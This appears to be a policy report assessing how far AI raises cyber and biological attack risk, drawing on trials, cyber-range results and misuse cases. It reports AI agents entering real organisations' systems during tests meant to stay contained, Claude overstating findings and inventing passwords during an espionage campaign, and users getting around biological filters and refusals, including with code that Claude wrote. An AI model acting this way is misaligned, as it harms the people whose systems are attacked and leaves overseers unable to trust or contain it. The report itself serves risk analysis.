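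The results of the biological trials are also hard to apply to chemical weapons because the tasks differ. The Active Site trial, for instance, tested work with cells, DNA and a virus, which chemical synthesis doesn't involve. Gupta and colleagues found that their model had different effects in different domains, and they conclude that developers must evaluate each domain separately.

Researchers could run a chemical laboratory trial safely by following Active Site's example. They could ask novices to make an ordinary, harmless compound with and without AI, then measure how much they produced and how pure it was.

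## Cyberattack trials, simulated networks and the risk to life

Researchers can test more of a cyberattack than of a chemical or biological attack because they can use a simulated network in place of a real one. They test whether AI helps a person attack, which requires a trial with people, and whether an AI agent can attack by itself once someone gives it a target. The distinction matters in law because California's statute on frontier developers refers to cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight".

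### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants could use AI. Some participants were novices, and others had a technical background. They worked on three attack chains, each a sequence of challenges that made up a complete operation against a practice system.

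Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain precisely. Suppose half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and 30% of them succeeded without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less precise, because it subtracts one uncertain gain from another. With similar numbers in both tiers, the interval for the 13-point difference would run from about −17 to +43. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gain more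 as limited.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they compare only people who finished. Those who finished with AI may have differed in skill from those who finished without it.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that it gave them some basic skills, some motivation to carry on, or both. This suggests that early success with a chatbot keeps some beginners from giving up, although these volunteers had no wish to harm anyone.

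The trial used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all with their safeguards on. Half of the roughly 78 people in the AI group met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals slowed them down, so the trial probably understates how much unrestricted versions of the same models could have helped.

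### The same challenges without the participants

RAND's researchers then gave the challenges to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The models worked through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and write software. They solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the trial had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges.

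The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do this work. That conclusion is an inference, because no novices took part in the second study. Still, the work required much less of the user than the biology trials did, since the agent carried it out once the user started it, while participants in the Active Site trial had to turn the model's advice into work with cells and DNA.

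The times and costs may make the models look more capable than they are. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so that run cost less than it would have on a fresh copy. This also suggests that an organisation that only partly cleans up after one intrusion makes the next one easier.

Most participants in the trial, which ended in January 2026, could not complete the task even with help. By April, a publicly available product could complete it by itself. The trial is still good evidence about chatbots in 2025, but it does not show that the agents that followed pose little risk.

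### Simulated company networks

The RAND challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player finds a weakness in a small practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. AISI has used similar exercises since 2023. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

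Such exercises test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an attacker must combine many steps. AISI built one called The Last Ones to imitate a small company. It has about 20 computers and other machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

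In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of improvement.

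OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. AISI first said it completed the simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and later said three. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole simulation.

Success on a long chain of steps can rise suddenly because small gains in reliability at each step multiply. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of them to complete the chain 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. An attacker can also retry, and a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, provided nobody notices the failures.

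AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates are uncertain for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and the newest models complete almost all of them.

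### An industrial range and a hardened one

A second range, Cooling Tower, matters more for the risk to life because it simulates an industrial control system, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains. Such systems, known as operational technology, are the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its industrial skills. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

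AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it stronger security and did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's two Astra models solved the range in every run they were able to finish. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level of cyber risk.

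| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

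The Astra counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to attribute to chance.

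A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, far less than the millions that Aum Shinrikyo was prepared to spend on its weapons. The low cost of repeated attempts is one of the main differences between cyberattacks and the other attacks in this report.

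A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models began with access to internal systems that they should have had to reach on their own, although they still had no passwords. The result therefore shows what they can do once inside a network, but is much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one protective feature that didn't work in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do for a user.

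If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each of an attack's 32 steps, independently of the others, only about 19% of attacks would go unnoticed to the end, even with a model that never failed a step. If the chance were 1%, about 72% would. An attack that is noticed may still succeed, particularly if it is fast and the security team has gone home.

RAND and AISI both want future tests to add defenders who can detect an attack and fight back. In NATO's annual cyber exercise in December 2026, some 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries, including power grids, against human hackers. One of the two Irish teams lost its simulated grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it, an officer told The Irish Times (*‘There is real pressure’*, 2026), while the other kept its grid running throughout. Many other countries did worse. The exercise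 didn't test AI attackers, but a similar one could.

Real networks are in some respects easier targets than Zero Energy, because many contain forgotten machines and old software, and their users make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise "any hardened organization". Haigh also said the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Yet he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

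Those two statements are compatible because an attacker with a particular target has to beat that target's defences, while criminals who will take money from anyone can try a thousand networks and exploit whichever ones they can get into. The evidence from the ranges therefore gives more reason to worry about indiscriminate crime than about an attack on one well-defended power station.

### How long restrictions last

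A company can withhold a dangerous model or monitor its users, but it can't do either with a competitor's open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with the leading closed models. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

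Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges, so by June 2026 people could probably download a model capable of much the same work and remove its refusals. AISI saw few refusals in its tests anyway, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get it to comply. A long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for either Claude model.

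An open-weight equivalent of Astra may not appear within seven months of the original. The comparison predates any open model that matches Mythos Preview, and AISI says it can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Haigh nevertheless expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

### Deaths in hospitals

None of these tests measures harm to people. Somebody who controls a company's network can steal its secrets or shut it down, but at most companies nobody would die as a result. The best evidence that a cyberattack can kill comes from hospitals.

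Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when an attack began.

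Criminals don't choose hospitals at random, so comparing attacked hospitals with ones that were never attacked could mislead. Neprash and colleagues instead compared them with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Their focus on patients already admitted also helps, because an attack can change who arrives afterwards. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere, the death rate among new patients may fall even though care has got worse. The study was not randomised, but it is much stronger evidence than anecdotes.

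The increase is relative, and Neprash told Connecticut Public (2023), before the study had been peer reviewed, that dying in hospital was still "a really unlikely event". If 3% of such patients would normally die in hospital, a rise of 36% takes this to about 4.1%, or 11 more deaths for every 1,000 patients. A hospital with 200 such patients would have about two extra deaths. An attack would have to affect more than 9,000 such patients, or about 46 such hospitals at once, to cause 100 extra deaths.

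This calculation leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulance had to drive further, and anyone who put off treatment. It also assumes an ordinary attack for money. An attacker who wanted to kill might do more damage, and an attack on a supplier that many hospitals share could affect dozens of them at once. Even so, the calculation suggests that a typical hospital attack may well kill someone but would kill far fewer people than a mass-casualty attack.

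A statistical study can show that more patients died than expected without identifying which of them would otherwise have lived, so it is much harder to attribute a particular death to a cyberattack. One mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during a ransomware attack. The hospital denied responsibility and the two sides settled, according to SecureWorld (2024), so no court decided whether the attack was to blame.

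The effects also depend on the kind of incident. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes an older study that found more deaths among heart-attack patients in the months and years after data breaches, which the researchers attributed to the way hospitals changed their security afterwards. If they were right, the response to an intrusion can lead to deaths even when the intruder only copied files. Those deaths should be counted separately from deaths due to ransomware, which immediately stops a hospital from working.

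### Power, water and industrial plant

Attacks on physical infrastructure could hurt more people at once. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017, others tampered with the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant stopped safely. Neither attack is publicly confirmed to have killed anyone. The Saudi case is more alarming because these systems are meant to prevent explosions and releases of toxic gas.

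To kill many people through a power grid or a chemical plant, an attacker who breaks in must also reach the machines that control the equipment, understand the physical process well enough to make it dangerous, and stop the staff from correcting the problem. Plants often have mechanical protections, such as relief valves, that don't depend on a computer. A power cut usually causes many deaths only if it lasts long enough for backup generators to fail, or for cold or heat to become dangerous.

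Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower shows that a model can get through an office network and complete an attack on simulated industrial controls. It doesn't show that the model could defeat a real plant's safety systems while operators tried to stop it, or that anyone outside the plant would be hurt.

The targets' vulnerability is better documented. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026, which describes energy systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant. It expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years, probably by hostile states, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

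States already have skilled hackers, so even modest help from AI could matter more to them than to a beginner. Presumably, though, fear of retaliation usually keeps a state from blacking out another country's hospitals. AI changes that calculation only if it makes an attack harder to trace or more likely to work.

### Large losses and lost lives

A cyberattack could cost 1,000 companies $1 million each, or $1 billion in total, without injuring anybody. The ranges are fairly direct evidence about that kind of loss, since The Last Ones and Zero Energy both imitate companies and the attacker wins by taking control of their systems. They are only indirect evidence about deaths, which depend on what the network is connected to.

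AI may also cause more deaths without causing a mass-casualty attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they work. Ransomware gangs attack hospitals for money, and patients die as a side effect. If AI led to 100 more hospital attacks a year, with two extra deaths in each, 200 more people would die, but no single attack would come close to killing 100.

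That would be a serious harm, and perhaps more likely than a catastrophe at a chemical plant. The number of attacks seems to be rising. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

### What defenders gain

A model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner, who can then fix it. Biological risk is different because a hospital can't make its patients immune with the advice that would help an attacker. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes three defensive uses of AI: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

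AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and says that every model found something worth fixing. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown flaws. It also warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will find and fix flaws in real software. The same warning applies to attackers, although they only need to find the flaws, not fix them.

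Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview and launching a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But if GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, that suggests the head start was short, not that the danger was small. Axios drew the same conclusion at the time.

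Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how thorough the defenders can be. If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, the attacker is almost certain (99.4%) to find at least one. If the defenders fix 90 of them, the chance is still about 40%, and it falls to 5% only when a single flaw is left. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, argues for a similar reason that AI may favour attackers. If the best models are expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

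On the other hand, a software company that fixes a flaw can protect all its customers at once, and it can use the model to look for flaws before it releases the product. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attacks leave out this benefit. No published study measures the help to attackers and defenders together, so nobody can yet say which group the models of 2026 have helped more.

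AI probably helps defenders least with the systems whose failure is most likely to kill people. A flaw that a model finds in an office program may be fixed by the next day, but the older machines that run factories and utilities are often difficult to patch or can't support modern security controls. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

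## Recorded attempts to misuse AI systems

Police investigations and AI companies' misuse reports cover people who were pursuing their own plans, unlike the volunteers in trials. These records can show that people try to use AI for harmful work, what they ask for, and how they react to a refusal.

Recorded attempts to misuse AI systems are a poor guide to how common such attempts are. The Wall Street Journal found that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to build biological weapons or make poisons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. If a service has 500 million users, 500 such people would be one in a million. Some of the users who asked were presumably curious, writing a thriller or testing the safeguards. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who probes chatbots for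 biological risks, sometimes poses as a crime writer, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), and anyone who saw only his messages might count him as a would-be attacker.

A record of a conversation can't show whether a plan depended on the AI's answer, or whether a refusal stopped it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who wanted help planning a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help.

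Some of the most alarming conversations on record come from experts who were not attempting an attack. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot, told The New York Times that it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it on public transport. He called its answers chilling. Companies whose chatbots took part in several similar conversations replied that these didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Such conversations are evidence of what a model will tell a specialist who knows what to ask.

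### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five groups of users whose research could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no company had published evidence of this kind before. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic says the users got around its ban on access from certain countries. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

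| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with data analysis, study design and writing | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
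| A catalogue of venom molecules, with a stated aim of finding new drugs | Helped build the catalogue and a program to optimise the molecules | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work would be done at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and set up the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator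 had described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus, but that the project was at a very early stage. It estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped much more. The company based this estimate on its own judgement, without a control group for comparison.

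Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these people intended harm. Research into how a virus adapts to mammals can provide early warning of a pandemic, and the proposed orthopoxvirus experiments were meant to weaken the virus by removing a gene. But someone who learns which gene helps a virus evade the immune system could use that knowledge to preserve or strengthen that ability.

The users' secrecy doesn't establish their intent. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide his location to use Claude for anything, including ordinary medical research. Getting round the biological filters is a somewhat stronger warning sign, but the filters also block some legitimate work. Anthropic told The New York Times that it accepts some over-refusal as a precaution. The most suspicious detail is probably that the researcher in the toxin case told Claude to keep the descriptions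 of certain proteins vague in official progress reports, though this could have been an attempt to protect unpublished work from rivals.

A scientist's good faith wouldn't guarantee that the research is harmless either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Outside experts went further than Anthropic. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought they supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. But Weber's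 description assumes that the work was meant for weapons, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

Weber and Monarez reviewed the report before publication, but Volz does not say that they examined the conversations behind it. No outsider has publicly confirmed any of the five cases, and the missing names make confirmation difficult. Anthropic shared its findings about the chikungunya platform with the authorities and other AI companies. There are no reports that anyone fell ill or made a weapon.

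The word "blocked" in the headline also needs qualification, because although the safeguards stopped the original chikungunya request, users in three of the five cases got substantial help with little or no interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because its filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, not specialists from studying new compounds. It concludes that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which already restricts access to its strongest models, though the report also contains a good deal that embarrasses the company.

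The cases are better evidence of demand among trained scientists than of danger from novices, partly because Anthropic looked for work that seemed harmless when each message was read alone. It regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, whom its filters would probably stop. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, highlight Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are evidence of state-linked research that routinely evades the company's controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

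### The alleged ricin plot in India

The five scientists may have meant no harm. In a case from India, investigators do allege murderous intent, but AI's contribution is much less clear. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and two other men. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged all three with conspiring to carry out a mass poisoning for the Islamic State group. *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, reports that the alleged plot involved ricin, a toxin found in castor beans. No court had tested the charges when IBTimes UK covered them in *Bio-Terror Alert*.

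The claim about AI comes mainly from a lead investigator, who told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that use AI. The newspaper dates the arrest to August, but Indian sources agree on November. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment. The agency's statement on the charges, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, describes foreign handlers, weapons and a home laboratory but does not mention AI.

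Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler and used search engines and ChatGPT for research. Indago's software generated the document from Indian press reports, and its staff edited only the formatting, so it is not an independent source. ChatGPT may have added nothing if the handler had already told the doctor what to do, or it may have cleared up something he didn't understand. To find out, investigators would have to compare his chat history with the handler's messages and see whether he acted on anything he learned only from ChatGPT.

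Nobody was poisoned. A source close to the investigation told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, 2025) that the doctor had not finished making the toxin and that its purity was unknown. The same source said his process "seemed to be perfect", but this is hard to assess before the forensic results are in. At the time, the police had no details of how the group planned to use the ricin, though other press reports described plans to contaminate drinking water and food at temples.

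Ricin plots long predate chatbots. An Indian defence institute, cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, counted more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators produced crude and very impure toxin. In the Indian case, a suspected terrorist apparently consulted a chatbot, but this doesn't show that he got any further than earlier plotters. According to Digi24, a Romanian news site, the Guardian concluded that it is unclear whether the AI tools' answers contributed at all.

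### The 2025 espionage campaign

In cyberattacks, the model can carry out the work itself, so its contribution should be easier to observe. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group, GTG-1002, that had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to try to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic said the AI had done 80 to 90% of the intrusion work against around 30 targets. SC Media notes that only a "handful" of the attempts succeeded.

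The figure of 80 to 90% could mean several things. If it refers to hours of labour, and the AI's share takes none of the attackers' time, a team can run five times as many operations at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. If it refers to the number of commands, the team could save much less time, because a person may spend longer on one difficult decision than on a hundred routine commands.

Checking the model's work takes time too. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude frequently overstated its findings and made up data, including passwords that didn't work. If the attackers still had to do 15% of the original work, and checking took the same amount of effort, their total would be 30% and their gain would fall from nearly sevenfold to a little over threefold.

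Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, criticised the complete lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could use to look for the same intruders. He thought existing defences would probably detect the common open-source tools the group had used. Other researchers said agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

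The objection about multi-step tasks is much weaker now, because within five months Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This makes a highly automated campaign more plausible in general, but it can't confirm a percentage for an earlier model. The missing technical evidence is still a good reason to treat the figure as Anthropic's own estimate. The figure also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody has published a comparison with the same group working without AI.

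Anthropic's September 2026 report is better documented and includes technical indicators for some cases. Anthropic reports that the way of working it saw in 2025 has spread to criminals, activists and lone operators. One Russian-speaking group automated much of its espionage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In July, Microsoft had described how the group stole data and delivered malware, which supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions, though not necessarily its account of how much of the work AI did.

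The damage in all these cases was considerable but not physical. The Russian-speaking group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Criminals working with AI stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and tried to extort money for it. Others claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which, if true, would be closer to a physical danger. Anthropic reports no deaths from any of the intrusions.

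### Agents that entered real systems

Some intrusions in 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests meant to stay within closed environments.

The Hugging Face case is unusually well confirmed by independent sources. The victim reported the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and METR later examined what the agents had done. The known harm was unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and there are no public reports of injuries.

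These incidents are evidence of how agents behave when nobody is supervising them closely, but they provide little evidence about uplift because no attacker was asking for help. They show that agents can get into some real systems, which tests on a simulated network can't show. But the developers had provided the agents, the computing power and an offensive task, and a criminal might be less well equipped. The incidents have prompted proposals for new government powers, partly because they suggest that agents could cause harm nobody intended.

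There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026).

### Cases that developers miss or don't publish

A developer can investigate only what happens on its own service, and it publishes only some of what it finds. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automatic detection, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Any pattern in the attackers' skill or nationality therefore reflects Anthropic's choice of cases as much as the attackers themselves.

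Larger counts also don't show how much misuse occurs, because the share detected is unknown. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on cyber activity. The total number of such accounts would be about 1,040 if it detected 80% of them, but about 83,000 if it detected 1%. A rise in bans could reflect more misuse or better detection. The number of bans also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one person may hold many accounts.

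Cases can also stay unpublished until somebody leaks them. The Wall Street Journal brought public attention to the hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI had suspended the accounts but not notified the authorities, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database. A company may stay silent for good reasons, such as an active investigation or the risk of harming an innocent scientist. It may also want to avoid bad publicity, although a frightening case, like a worrying trial result, can help its reputation.

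The biggest gap in the record concerns open-weight models. When someone runs one on their own computer, no company can read the conversations, ban the user or count them. Police might find the conversations if they seized the computer, but something else would have to lead them to the user first. The user whom OpenAI caught planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister described an operation with hundreds of staff that also used locally run models. OpenAI learned about the local models only because he shared his status reports with ChatGPT.

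Comparing misuse across models by counting reported cases is risky. If closed services strengthen their safeguards and the more careful attackers switch to downloaded models, the number of published cases will fall even if the number of attackers does not. The attackers who still appear in reports will tend to be careless or to need a capability that only the leading closed models have.

### No mass-casualty attack so far

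No mass-casualty attack appears to have been credibly attributed to AI assistance as of late 2026. Biological attacks of any size are rare. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small ones since 1970.

The car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 killed 11 people, according to the charge sheet described in The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*. Investigators allege that one of the accused had searched YouTube and asked ChatGPT for advice on making a rocket. But the weapon in the attack was a car full of explosives, so the alleged searches don't show that AI helped to build it. ThePrint reported at the time that police had found no connection between this attack and the ricin case.

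The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that AI adds little risk, because such events were rare before chatbots existed. Suppose that, without AI, non-state groups would carry out a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack once every 20 years on average. The chance of no attack in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would be about 82%. If AI had tripled the rate throughout that time, the chance of no attack would still be about 55%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the tripled rate at about 40%.

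Even that calculation probably makes the record look more reassuring than it is. The models available for most of those four years were much weaker than today's, and a serious plot can take years to prepare. Investigators may also never learn that an attacker used AI, particularly if he ran the model on his own computer and then destroyed it.

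## Expert forecasts and developers' risk decisions

Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that counting them can't show how much AI changes the risk. Forecasters try to estimate the change anyway, and AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

### Forecasting the Active Site trial

Active Site's laboratory trial gave forecasters an unusual chance to make predictions that could be checked within months. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and forecasters, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the trial's result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

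| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

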